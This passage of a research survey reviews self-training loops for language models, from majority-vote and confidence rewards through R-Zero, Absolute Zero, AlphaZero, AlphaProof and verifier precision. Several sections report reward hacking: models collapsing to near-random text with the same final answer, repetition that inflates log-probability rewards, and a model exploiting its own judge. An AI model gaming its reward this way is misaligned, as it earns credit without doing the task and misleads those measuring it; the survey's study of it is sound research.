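He, Zuo and colleagues made the most thorough study of these signals. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analysed reinforcement learning without known answers (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). Let p be the probability of the majority answer. With the usual penalty β for moving away from the current model, the best response to the majority-vote reward changes p to

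p′ = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, an answer that starts with probability 0.40 rises to 0.64, 0.83, 0.93 and 0.97 over four rounds. Real training takes smaller steps, so the probability rises more slowly. The theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every update makes it more likely. Under those conditions, its probability approaches one, while the solutions that lead to it keep their relative probabilities. He et al. extend the analysis to the confidence-based rewards, which also sharpen the model's initial preferences.

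They checked this by training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on 25 problems one at a time, with average log-probability as the reward. Its greedy answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only increased the model's confidence in its initial answer.

Sharpening of this kind raises accuracy if confidence tracks correctness. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with probability 60% are right 60% of the time. Suppose a calibrated model divides its attempts between three answers in the proportions 60%, 20% and 20%. Over many such questions, a single attempt is right with probability

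0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.44

and the most common answer is right with probability 0.6. Training on the vote can therefore raise accuracy from 44% to 60% without teaching the model anything about which questions it gets wrong.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that models with only pretraining, including those with under a billion parameters, are generally well calibrated when they answer straight away. They lose this calibration on mathematics when they reason step by step. But the paper also describes a kind of miscalibration where voting works very well, because the most common answer is almost always right even though the model gives it a probability far below 100%.

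Training on confidence then destroys the link between confidence and accuracy that made it useful. In the example, the model ends up giving its favourite answer every time and is still right only 60% of the time. If it was 95% sure of its answer to another question, it now always gives that answer too, so its confidence no longer shows which answer is more likely to be right. Other kinds of reward have a similar effect. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that training on rewards makes models overconfident, while training them to predict example answers keeps them calibrated. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models trained to follow instructions were significantly worse calibrated than their pretrained versions.

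### The rise and the fall

In practice, accuracy falls, often far below where it started. If training only moved the model's answers to each problem towards the initial majority answer, accuracy would rise to that of the first majority vote and stay there.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes among 32 attempts per problem. With two of their three problem sets, the model did about as well at its peak as one trained on known answers. With the third, DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 competition problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The reward jumped at the same moment because the model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which earns a perfect score for agreement.

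*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) followed one such collapse, in which Qwen3-1.7B-Base ended up answering "1" to nearly every problem. Its training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of problems whose answer is 1. The paper's remedy is to leave the final answer's tokens out of the update, so that training reinforces only the reasoning before them. Accuracy then stayed close to the level reached by training on known answers.

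He and colleagues tested whether better settings could prevent the fall. They tuned the temperature, the batch size, the penalty and the number of attempts for five rewards, again training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse, and the most stable combination still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems. The rewards failed in different ways:

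- Majority voting and self-certainty declined slowly and didn't collapse within one pass.
- Sequence probability led to very short answers.
- Token entropy and average log-probability led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict and improves the average.

Self-certainty can also fail more severely. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026), it kept rising in two small models while their accuracy on mathematics problems fell to zero. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, saw a similar rise and collapse in models that learned from an automatic code grader, so internal signals aren't the only cause of such falls.

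With majority voting, much of the instability comes from letting the labels change along with the model. Shafayat and colleagues took a vote among the original model's answers and used the stored results as labels throughout training. Training was much more stable and reached a similar accuracy. The stored votes contained no more information than the original model did, so this result fits the view that the early gains come from sharpening, which strengthens the model's initial preferences. The collapse is a different process because it replaces those preferences.

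A model that collapses to answering "1" to every question agrees perfectly with itself across attempts at each question, but its answers contradict one another, since they imply that 2 + 3 equals 7 × 8. Internal coherence maximization checks answers to different questions against one another, so it would penalize at least some of these contradictions. The experiments are therefore evidence against rewarding agreement on each question separately, but they provide much less evidence about coherence across questions. That broader approach can also collapse, as the sampling procedure of Qiu and colleagues sometimes did when it relied only on its latest answers.

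### Why large problem sets collapse and small ones don't

He and colleagues trained the same model for 600 steps on between 32 and 16,384 DAPO problems. Runs with 32 or 128 problems remained stable, and runs with 512 or more collapsed. When they repeated the runs on the smaller sets with three random seeds, training never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512.

Shafayat and colleagues had suggested a reason when they trained a model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 without using the answers. With so few problems, the model's attempts at each one soon agree. Every response then earns the same reward, so none is better than average and the updates stop. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the model still disagrees with itself, so training keeps pushing it toward easy ways to reach agreement. A small set also changes the model less overall, according to He and colleagues.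 After training on 32 problems, its KL divergence from the original was 0.057, about half the value after training on 512.

Training on a small set of problems can stay stable even when the labels are wrong. He et al. picked 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers was right, yet scores on two separate competitions had improved. They argue that the model's greater confidence spreads to other problems, including some where the answer it already preferred is correct. They also mention that early gains may come from learning the expected answer format.

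Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains why all the problems should drift towards one answer. In Ding's model, each of N yes-or-no problems has its own adjustable number, and all of them share another number that moves every answer in the same direction, like a general preference for "yes". If the model gives "yes" probability p and each vote has three attempts, the average push towards "yes" is

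F(p) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

A negative value is a push towards "no". The push towards the favoured answer is strongest when that answer has probability 0.79. Below that probability, a slight shift towards "yes" across all problems grows, because it strengthens the push on problems that lean towards "yes" and weakens the opposite push on those that lean towards "no". When the favoured answer's probability is above 0.79, the shift dies away.

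The number of problems matters because each problem's own number receives only 1/N of the training, while the shared number receives a contribution from every problem. With more problems, each one stays undecided for longer, which gives the general shift more time to grow. Collapse sets in at roughly

N ≈ 2.6 / (λ² × ln(0.096/F(p)))

where λ is the strength of the shared influence, p is the initial probability of each problem's favoured answer, 0.096 is the largest value of F, and 2.6 comes from simulations. With λ = 0.1 and p = 0.62, the formula gives about 500 problems, and the simulated threshold was 536.

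Ding then trained a small network to identify which of two groups of three digits had the larger sum. A version designed to have no shared direction never collapsed, and adding one back caused collapse. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the theory doesn't reliably predict when a real network will fail. Predictions based on the network before training were right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. One confident network that should have been safe according to the theory collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Rewarding a balance of "yes" and "no" didn't preserve accuracy, because the network stopped giving a single answer but settled on another pattern unrelated to the sums.

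The theory fits the observation that models that start out more certain take longer to collapse. In experiments by He and colleagues, almost all rewards from Qwen2.5-1.5B were wrong by step 200, while a version with further training on worked examples kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout. They propose using the time to collapse as a test of a model. They ran seven models with settings that speed up collapse and counted the steps until fewer than 1% of rewards were correct, which took between 14 and 195 steps. The models that lasted longest also tended to gain most from training on known answers, and the test used less than a fifth as many tokens as that training.

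Training on easier problems also helps. When Shafayat and colleagues used only the third of DAPO on which the model's votes agreed most, the collapse came much later, and performance was comparable to training on the whole set with known answers. This way of choosing problems doesn't require known answers, but it leaves out the questions on which the model has most to learn.

### When the model also writes the questions

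The loop in *R-Zero* (2025) comes closer to being closed, because one copy of the model, the Challenger, writes the questions for another, the Solver. If a fraction p of the Solver's attempts agree with the majority, the Challenger's reward is

1 − 2 × |p − ½|

with a deduction for repetitive questions. The reward is highest when half the attempts agree.

This design steers training towards questions where the majority vote is least reliable. If a model is calibrated, an answer that wins half the attempts is right only half the time. VentureBeat reports that the accuracy of R-Zero's labels, judged against a stronger model, fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. In *AERO* (2026), which also seeks out harder questions, majority votes were right only 35.06% of the time by the fifth round.

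Wang and colleagues ran R-Zero for 15 rounds to see how long the gains last. They wanted a warning that doesn't depend on known answers, so they measured how much new content each round adds:

1. Train a very small language model on all the questions and solutions from the previous round.
2. Measure how badly it predicts each token of that text, on average.
3. Do the same for the new round's text and subtract the first figure from the second.

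A round has added little if its text is just as easy to predict as the previous round's. In theory, the difference in predictability equals the KL divergence between the two rounds' texts plus the change in their entropy. This difference reached zero in the third round, one round before accuracy peaked. By the fifteenth round, the model had lost solutions it used to find. Its chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts had fallen from 75.4% to 55.6%, and the average number of different correct approaches per problem from 2.6 to 1.4.

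In all six methods that Wang and colleagues followed, including Absolute Zero, the measure dropped below a warning level one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping after two consecutive low rounds would have given an average accuracy of 46.3%, within a point of what the best possible stopping time would have given. Running to the end gave 39.0%. However, the measure detects only novelty. A round of new mistakes would also be hard to predict, so a high value doesn't show that a loop is still improving.

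### When the model checks its own solutions

He and colleagues compared a model's own checks with average log-probability as rewards on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote an expression and then, under a different prompt, judged whether it was correct. Rewards from these checks worked much better than log-probability for both models they tried. Around step 200, the model began to exploit its own judge, and the share of correct rewards fell. That share then recovered and stayed above one half while the model continued to improve.

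He and colleagues class this as an external reward, although the model does the checking. The more useful distinction is that working out an expression, unlike a vote, can overturn a confident answer. The method depends on the model doing the check correctly. Qwen3-1.7B-Base improved with only one of two judging prompts, while the version trained to follow instructions improved with both, from above 60% to over 80%.

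Checking is harder when it requires following an argument. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles in which the solver has to work out which people are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie. The models trained on puzzles with two or three people and were tested on puzzles with up to eight. Each model judged each of its own solutions several times, and training favoured those it usually accepted over those it usually rejected. In a second method, the model also revised solutions in response to its own criticism.

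| Model | Before training | Own verdicts | Own criticism and revision | Known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

The figures for the models' own verdicts are the best of four thresholds for accepting a solution, so they are slightly high. Gains shrank with further rounds. Three rounds took the 4B model to 44.1%, still below a single round with known answers. One round with its own verdicts followed by one with known answers took it to 53.2%. The chance of solving a puzzle in at least one of 32 attempts hardly changed, as expected from sharpening. On general mathematics questions, many without a simple answer to check, the 4B model gained only 1.6 points on one standard test.

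*Self-Verified Distillation* uses much stricter checks. The model writes eight solutions to each question. For each solution, it tries to reconstruct the question from the solution alone and compares the result with the original, then checks the facts and logic, and finally judges whether the answer is correct. It repeats every check five times and keeps only solutions that pass them all. Training on these raised Qwen3-4B from 59.3% to 69.3% on AIME 2026 and from 39.3% to 46.0% on HMMT, another competition. The average gain was 8.4 points, compared with 4.9 when the only check was asking the model five times whether each solution was correct. Comparing the questions, which tests whether a question and its answer are coherent, may explain some of the gain, but the method doesn't isolate that check's effect.

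Applying the same checks at test time, without training, gave 68.0% and 45.3% but took up to 168 calls to the model per problem. The trained model scored slightly higher with one call, so training clearly amortized the checks. However, the researchers used benchmarks with known answers to choose which version of the trained model to report.

Training on unchecked solutions made the same model worse at programming, which seems to contradict the gains from unchecked solutions in the Apple experiments. The sampling temperature of 0.8 used here may explain the difference. According to the theory of locks and forks, training on samples drawn at a temperature below one narrows the model's choices at forks as well as at locks.

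Self-Verified Distillation trains for a single round, so it doesn't show whether the checks would stay reliable if the judge kept learning from its own verdicts. Li and colleagues trained a judge this way over repeated rounds, and it ended up rejecting nearly every reply. Each round began in a fresh context, and the judge's criticisms looked reasonable within any one round, so the change in its standard was visible only when rounds were compared. A model can check a Countdown expression by redoing the arithmetic, but there is no such calculation for deciding whether a reply is concise enough.

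## What loops checked by fixed rules have achieved

Some loops use a fixed program, such as a proof checker or one that applies the rules of a game, to judge outputs, so the standard can't drift as the model changes. These loops are the clearest examples of a system acquiring knowledge that nobody gave it. The best known is AlphaZero, a game-playing program from 2017. Its network guesses a good move, and a slow search improves on that guess. Training then teaches the network to make the better guess without searching, and the next search starts from the improved network.

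### How AlphaZero learned chess

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started with a network whose parameters were random and never showed it a human game. For any position, the network gives a probability p(a) for each move a, and an estimate v of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Training repeats four steps:

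1. Search: simulate 800 possible continuations of the game. The simulations favour moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, and that few earlier simulations have tried.
2. Play: pick a move at random, in proportion to how many simulations began with it.
3. Score: at the end of the game, apply the rules to get the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1.
4. Train: move the network's probabilities towards the search's share of simulations for each move, π(a), and its estimates towards the actual results.

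The last step minimizes

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) × log p(a) + c × ‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over all moves and the final term keeps the parameters θ small.

Suppose the network gives a knight move a probability of 10%, but the simulations show that the move wins a piece. The search might then spend 480 of its 800 simulations on that move, so training raises its probability towards 60%. Without the search to look ahead, the network would train on moves drawn from its own probabilities, and the changes would cancel out on average, as they do for a language model trained to copy its own text.

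Silver and colleagues list all the knowledge of the games that they built into the program. It had the complete rules, which it used to simulate moves and score finished games. The network's inputs and outputs matched the grid of the board. The typical number of legal moves determined how much randomness the search added, and very long games of chess counted as draws. The program had no opening theory, piece values or advice on strategy.

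DeepMind trained separate AlphaZero networks for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), using 5,000 of Google's machine-learning chips (TPUs) to play the training games. Each network then played 100 games against a leading program.

| Game | Games of self-play | Training time | Opponent | Wins, draws, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28, 72, 0 |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90, 2, 8 |
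| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero, after three days of training | 60, 0, 40 |

Those matches allowed only one minute per move. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports a longer match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, with three hours per game and extra time for each move. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six.

### Where the knowledge came from

The rules of chess fit on a page or two, so nearly everything in the network's parameters must have come from computation. Anyone with the rules, the training code and the random numbers could reproduce all 44 million games, so the results add no information to those inputs. If the results were observations of the outside world, they could carry about 70 million bits.

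At first the network's estimates are useless, and the only reliable values come from simulations that reach the end of a game. Training on these should teach the network to recognise positions just before checkmate. A later search that reaches such a position can use the network's estimate instead of playing it out, so it can evaluate slightly earlier positions, which the network learns next. Repeating this can spread reliable estimates backwards from the end of the game.

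AlphaZero's training is amortization, but it goes further than sharpening, in which the starting model's own scores set the target. Each improvement to the network also improves the search, which gives the network a better target. The rules keep the process from drifting because every game ends in a result that the network can't alter.

The stored knowledge replaces a lot of search. In the 2017 match, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 70 million. The network had evidently learned patterns that apply to new positions, since it could have memorized only a tiny fraction of possible positions.

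Some of these patterns match human ideas. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) found that many concepts used by human players could be accurately predicted from the network's internal activity. They became predictable around the time the network's knowledge of openings was developing rapidly. Other patterns seem to have been new. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) extracted concepts from the network and kept those that another AI system could learn and that differed from patterns in human games. Four top grandmasters then studied example positions illustrating these concepts, and all four improved on their earlier performance. The sample is small, but the result suggests that some of what the network had learned was both unfamiliar to experts and general enough to teach.

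Games have two advantages that most subjects lack. The rules settle who has won, and self-play always supplies an opponent of the right strength. Mathematics has proof checkers to settle whether a proof is correct, but it has no obvious equivalent of an opponent of the right strength.

### Geometry without human examples

Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, got their supply of problems from random numbers. Their system, AlphaGeometry, combines a language model with a symbolic engine, an ordinary program that applies fixed rules of geometry and algebra. They made the training data as follows:

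1. Draw random geometric premises, such as a triangle with certain extra points. They did this nearly a billion times.
2. Let the engine deduce everything it can from the premises.
3. For each conclusion, trace back which premises the proof needed.
4. If the proof uses points that the conclusion doesn't depend on, remove them from the problem and make adding them part of the solution.

The last step turns an easy deduction into a hard problem, much as multiplying two primes creates a factoring problem with a known answer. For example, one proof that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles adds the midpoint of the third side. An engine that only draws conclusions about existing points would not add that midpoint.

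The process produced about 100 million theorems with proofs, and around 9% of the proofs needed added points. None of the theorems matched any of the 30 olympiad test problems. A language model trained from scratch on this material then suggested points to add, and the engine worked out the other proof steps. The engine solved 14 problems alone, 18 with rules of thumb designed by people, and 25 with the trained model's suggestions.

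AlphaGeometry's model trained only on data made by the engine, not on its own output, so it isn't a self-training loop. But it shows that a network can learn, from fixed rules and random numbers, a skill that the engine applying those rules doesn't have.

### AlphaProof

AlphaProof trains on its own proofs. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe it as inspired by AlphaZero, with the proof checker Lean in place of the rules of a game. Each move is a tactic, a command that carries out one step of a proof. A neural network suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain, and a search uses both to explore possible proofs.

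AlphaProof began with far more human knowledge than AlphaZero. Its network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then on about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean. It also needed a supply of statements to prove, whereas AlphaZero could start every game of chess from the same position. The researchers therefore took about a million problems that people had written in ordinary language and used a version of Google's Gemini model to translate them into about 80 million Lean statements.

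Many of the translations were wrong. On 50 representative olympiad problems, the translator's first attempt was right 60% of the time. These errors did less harm than one might expect, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement, and Lean can check a proof or disproof of it. The system chooses at random whether to try to prove or disprove each statement.

In the main loop, the system favours statements that are new or that it has solved only some of the time. Lean checks every step, and the system trains on successful proofs and disproofs and discards failed attempts. Human-written proofs make up a tenth of each training batch. This phase took about 80,000 TPU days, equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 20 days. The final version solved about 30% of past olympiad problems with 300 simulations each, a rate earlier versions couldn't match even with far more search.

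For the hardest problems, the system runs a second loop on a single statement. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the statement, such as simpler cases, generalizations and possible intermediate results. A copy of AlphaProof then trains on the ones it can prove or disprove, while continuing to attempt the original.

| Computation per problem | Past International Mathematical Olympiad problems solved | Putnam university competition problems solved |
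|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The second loop comes close to self-training without outside answers. People supply the target and 791 examples of how to write a variant, but no proof of the target or of any variant. Lean only checks whether a proof follows from the axioms.

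At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. Each solution took two to three days of training on variants of the problem. A successor to AlphaGeometry solved the geometry problem, and together the two systems scored 28 out of 42 points, enough for a silver medal. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Hubert and colleagues point out that competition problems use a fixed set of concepts, whereas research often requires inventing new ones.

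### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Competition problems have known solutions, but the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, had no proof until Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released one on November 20, 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Alpöge found it with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

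The axioms determined whether the hypothesis was true before anyone knew the answer, and the proof required no new observation of the world. Computation and checking can therefore produce results that aren't in anyone's training data.

Levent Alpöge says he guided Claude's approach to the proof until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Suggesting which approach to try can save a lot of search, so the proof doesn't show what Claude would have found without him.

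Finding a proof also differs from learning in a loop. A model can find a proof that a checker accepts without any change to the model's parameters. The proof becomes part of a self-training loop only if the model then trains on it, and the loop teaches something general only if that training helps with other problems. Schaul imagined a sealed system that would prove the Riemann hypothesis after building up its own lemmas. The actual proof shows that computation could reach the goal, but not that a sealed loop would have reached it.

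### Programs as self-made problems

In Absolute Zero, a model writes and solves its own programming tasks, so people don't need to supply the problems. Zhao and colleagues use three types of task. For example, a program might add up the totals of every run of adjacent numbers in a list, then add the digits of the result. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, the total is 50, so the output is 5.

- In deduction, the model sees the program and the list and has to predict the output, 5.
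- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and has to find a list that works. A list containing only the number 5 would do.
- In induction, it sees several lists with their outputs and has to write the program.

If the model solves its own task in a share s of its attempts, it earns a reward for proposing the task of

1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

In Absolute Zero, a task solved in one of eight attempts earns a reward of 0.875, and an impossible or trivial task earns nothing. R-Zero relies on majority votes and gives its highest reward when half of the attempts agree. Absolute Zero can favour harder tasks because the interpreter supplies the right answer even when most attempts are wrong.

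Training on these tasks raised the average mathematics scores of two models with 7 billion parameters by 10.9 and 15.2 percentage points, although every task was about programs. Larger models gained more. Coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points across mathematics and programming combined. The models' earlier training had included a great deal of human mathematics, so the most likely explanation is that practice with programs helped them use what they had learned.

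The interpreter also runs each task's program before the task enters the training set, to make sure that the program works. This check may matter as much as marking the answers. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested the check separately in a similar loop, where it admitted a program only if it ran without errors and gave the same output twice. The model initially predicted program outputs with about 14% accuracy.

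| Reward for solving tasks | Accuracy with the gate | Accuracy without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matches the interpreter's output | 71% | Below 1% |
| Answer agrees with the model's other attempts | 67% | Below 1% |

Without the gate, the training set filled with programs whose output depended on chance or on how the computer displays numbers, so even rewards based on the interpreter's output became uninformative. A model rewarded for agreement learned to give the same answer in every attempt, whether or not it was right. When the gate let through just 5% of the programs that failed its test, the gap between the agreement reward and actual accuracy during training widened from 0.16 to 0.44, though accuracy on separate test problems held up until the gate let through a much larger share.

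Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough for stability. That holds in their experiments but not in general, because He and colleagues saw majority-vote training collapse on competition problems that all had definite answers. The gate also relies on the interpreter, so even the loop that rewarded agreement depended on something outside the model.

### What a checker's mistakes cost

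A filter can mistakenly accept bad outputs or reject good ones. Its precision is the share of accepted outputs that are good. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how each kind of mistake affects training.

In the main experiment, a model with 14 billion parameters wrote complete video games from one-paragraph descriptions. It first trained on 111 reference projects. In each of three rounds, it then wrote new games, and the researchers kept those that launched in a game engine without errors. They retrained the original model on the kept games and the reference projects. They tested it on kinds of games absent from the training data, such as puzzle and rhythm games. The share of attempts that launched without errors rose from 8.8% to 13.6%, then 30.9%, then 42.2%.

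The benefit disappeared with a weaker filter that only checked whether the engine could open a project and quit. This filter accepted 887 of the first 888 games, of which only 73 passed the strict test. One round of training on the same number of games from this filter left the launch rate at 8.6%. Adding extra copies of the reference projects lowered it to 5.6%, so the gain came from the new working games, not from extra training.

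A game can launch without following its description. According to a separate judge that had no role in training, the share of attempts that both launched and followed the description rose from 5.0% to 14.4%. The model therefore improved at more than the filter measured, but most of the games that launched still didn't follow their descriptions.

Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of precision directly, using programming problems with hidden tests. They gave a smaller model 1,300 solutions in every run and varied how many were correct.

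| Share of training solutions that were correct | Gain on new problems (percentage points) | Gain if proportional to precision |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.39 | 7.39 |
| 87.5% | 6.32 | 6.47 |
| 75% | 5.37 | 5.54 |
| 50% | 3.59 | 3.70 |
| 25% | 1.89 | 1.85 |

The gain was almost exactly proportional to the filter's precision, the share of accepted solutions that were correct. Rejecting correct solutions barely reduced the gain, provided that enough remained to fill the training set. Hiding three quarters of the correct solutions to each problem changed the result by −0.03 points, while replacing a quarter of the training solutions with wrong ones lowered it by 1.58. Generating four times as many candidates added 1.62 points with the strict filter but produced no clear gain with a weaker one that accepted partly correct programs.

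This result applies to loops that keep good outputs and discard the rest. In reinforcement learning, wrongly rejecting a correct answer does more damage, because training then pushes the model away from that answer. When the checker gave no reward to a quarter of correct answers, the model's accuracy during training was 0.608, compared with 0.696 with a perfect checker.

### When the tasks run out

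A loop with a precise checker can still run short of useful problems. Even the stable runs of Pu and colleagues reached a ceiling, which they attribute to the model's limited ability to invent new problems. According to *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, the model in Absolute Zero tended to propose trivial tasks, such as programs that return their input unchanged.

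In the same paper, researchers ran Absolute Zero's procedure for nine rounds with Qwen2.5-3B, using the Python interpreter to check both the tasks and the answers. After each round, they estimated the new tasks' epiplexity, which is how much structure a model could learn from them.

The rewards for solving tasks rose overall, but the estimated structure did not. In abduction tasks, the solving reward rose from 0.15 to 0.94, while the estimate rose from 49,000 bits to 183,000 and then fell back to 49,000. The reward for proposing these tasks fell, as one would expect if the model found its own tasks easier and easier. The paper also reports that the model's problem-solving declined and that its tasks became repetitive.

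The estimates themselves are open to doubt. For each type of task, they mostly jump between two levels, such as about 76,000 and 460,000 bits for induction. The method trains a model on the tasks for several passes and reports the value from whichever pass gives the shortest overall description. A change in which pass is chosen could cause these jumps even if the tasks barely changed. The rising rewards therefore support the claim that reward is a poor guide to progress more strongly than the jumps support any claim about the tasks.

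The paper proposes three remedies:

- Let the roles improve together. Setting and checking a problem is often easier than solving it, so a model can train itself to solve problems beyond its current reach. Its improved problem-solving then has to feed back into the tasks it sets, for instance by starting from a good solution and writing a question to fit it.
- Increase the model's capacity as the loop continues, with more parameters or longer reasoning. A model of fixed size may be unable to absorb richer material, or may run out of room before it finishes a long solution.
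- Look for outside material. The model should use its failures to decide what to look up, then write new tasks based on what it finds.

The researchers didn't test a loop with all three remedies. In a separate experiment, tasks written by stronger models contained more learnable structure, which supports the first remedy. But making the learner larger increased the estimated structure at first and then reduced it, so extra capacity alone isn't a reliable remedy.

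*CompassPlay* (2026) adds a small amount of outside guidance for the task-setting model. It keeps Absolute Zero's programming tasks but changes the reward for proposing them. A task scores well if training on it would move the model's parameters in a similar direction as training on the solutions to 32 mathematics problems from an existing dataset. Those problems never appear in the model's prompts, but they influence which programs it learns to write.

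This problem is harder in subjects without a checker. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) describes how a model that sets its own open-ended tasks drifts towards tidy, familiar ones and neglects rarer material such as subtle metaphors. There is also no reliable success rate to show whether a task is too easy or too hard, so Absolute Zero's reward and AlphaProof's way of choosing statements would both need a substitute for the checker.

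## Whether training reaches answers the original model could not

When a model scores higher after training against a checker, it may now be reliably finding solutions that the original model found only occasionally, in which case training has redistributed its ability. Training has added new ability if the model now finds solutions that the original would practically never have produced.

Researchers usually test this by comparing the two models' pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose the original model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average. Its pass@1 is 0.1%, but its pass@1,000 is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If training raises pass@1 to 50%, the trained model leads by about 50 points at one attempt and 37 points at 1,000, and the two are almost equal at 10,000. If the original model succeeds only once in a billion attempts, it will not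 catch up at any practical k.

With many attempts per problem, the original model can even solve more problems than the trained one. Suppose the original solves each of two problems in 10% of attempts, while the trained model solves one in 90% of attempts and never solves the other. Training has raised the average pass@1 from 10% to 45%, but lowered pass@100 from almost 100% to 50%.

### Original models that catch up

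Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in most of their comparisons of models before and after reinforcement learning with checked answers. The comparisons covered mathematics, programming and problems with images. The mathematics models were LLaMA-3.1-8B and versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the largest k was between 128 and 1,024. The trained models led at small k, but the originals caught up and usually overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the original 32B model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128.

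Longer training widened the gap. The table shows one run with Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 hard mathematics problems, with 821 others held back for testing.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
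| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The original 7B model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, and a trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. On one block of a programming benchmark, a trained model solved 20 problems, including one that the original had missed.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for school mathematics. Training corrected a small model's answers to 29 problems that it had gotten wrong with greedy decoding, but the original model could also solve each of them within 64 attempts.

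Part of the explanation is that the model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails, because all the attempts then earn the same reward. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to get round this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave models a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 problems at or beyond the edge of the models' ability, then applied reinforcement learning, and did this for three rounds. Across five models, this raised the average pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The teacher's solutions are an outside signal that carries much more information than a verdict of right or wrong.

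A model can use what training teaches without the narrowing at large k. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues where the original model took about 4% of its tokens from a trained model, it solved 67.5% of the AIME problems over 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. The borrowed tokens brought most of the accuracy, and the original model's more varied text helped it solve additional problems.

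### Problems that only trained models solved

The contrary results come mostly from tasks that are rare in pretraining data. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) cite ProRL, a 2025 project that extended the range of two-dimensional letter puzzles a model could solve. For a cleaner case, they used Manufactoria, an old computer game about building factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the game and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen the solutions.

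On one family of these puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved nothing in 128 attempts per puzzle. Training that rewarded only complete solutions did not help. Sun and colleagues therefore began by giving partial credit for each test a program passed, which let the model find a few complete solutions, and then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose suddenly. The final model solved the whole family, including 100 puzzles absent from training. In other experiments, trained models did fairly well on harder versions of familiar problems and on some new combinations of skills, but poorly on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

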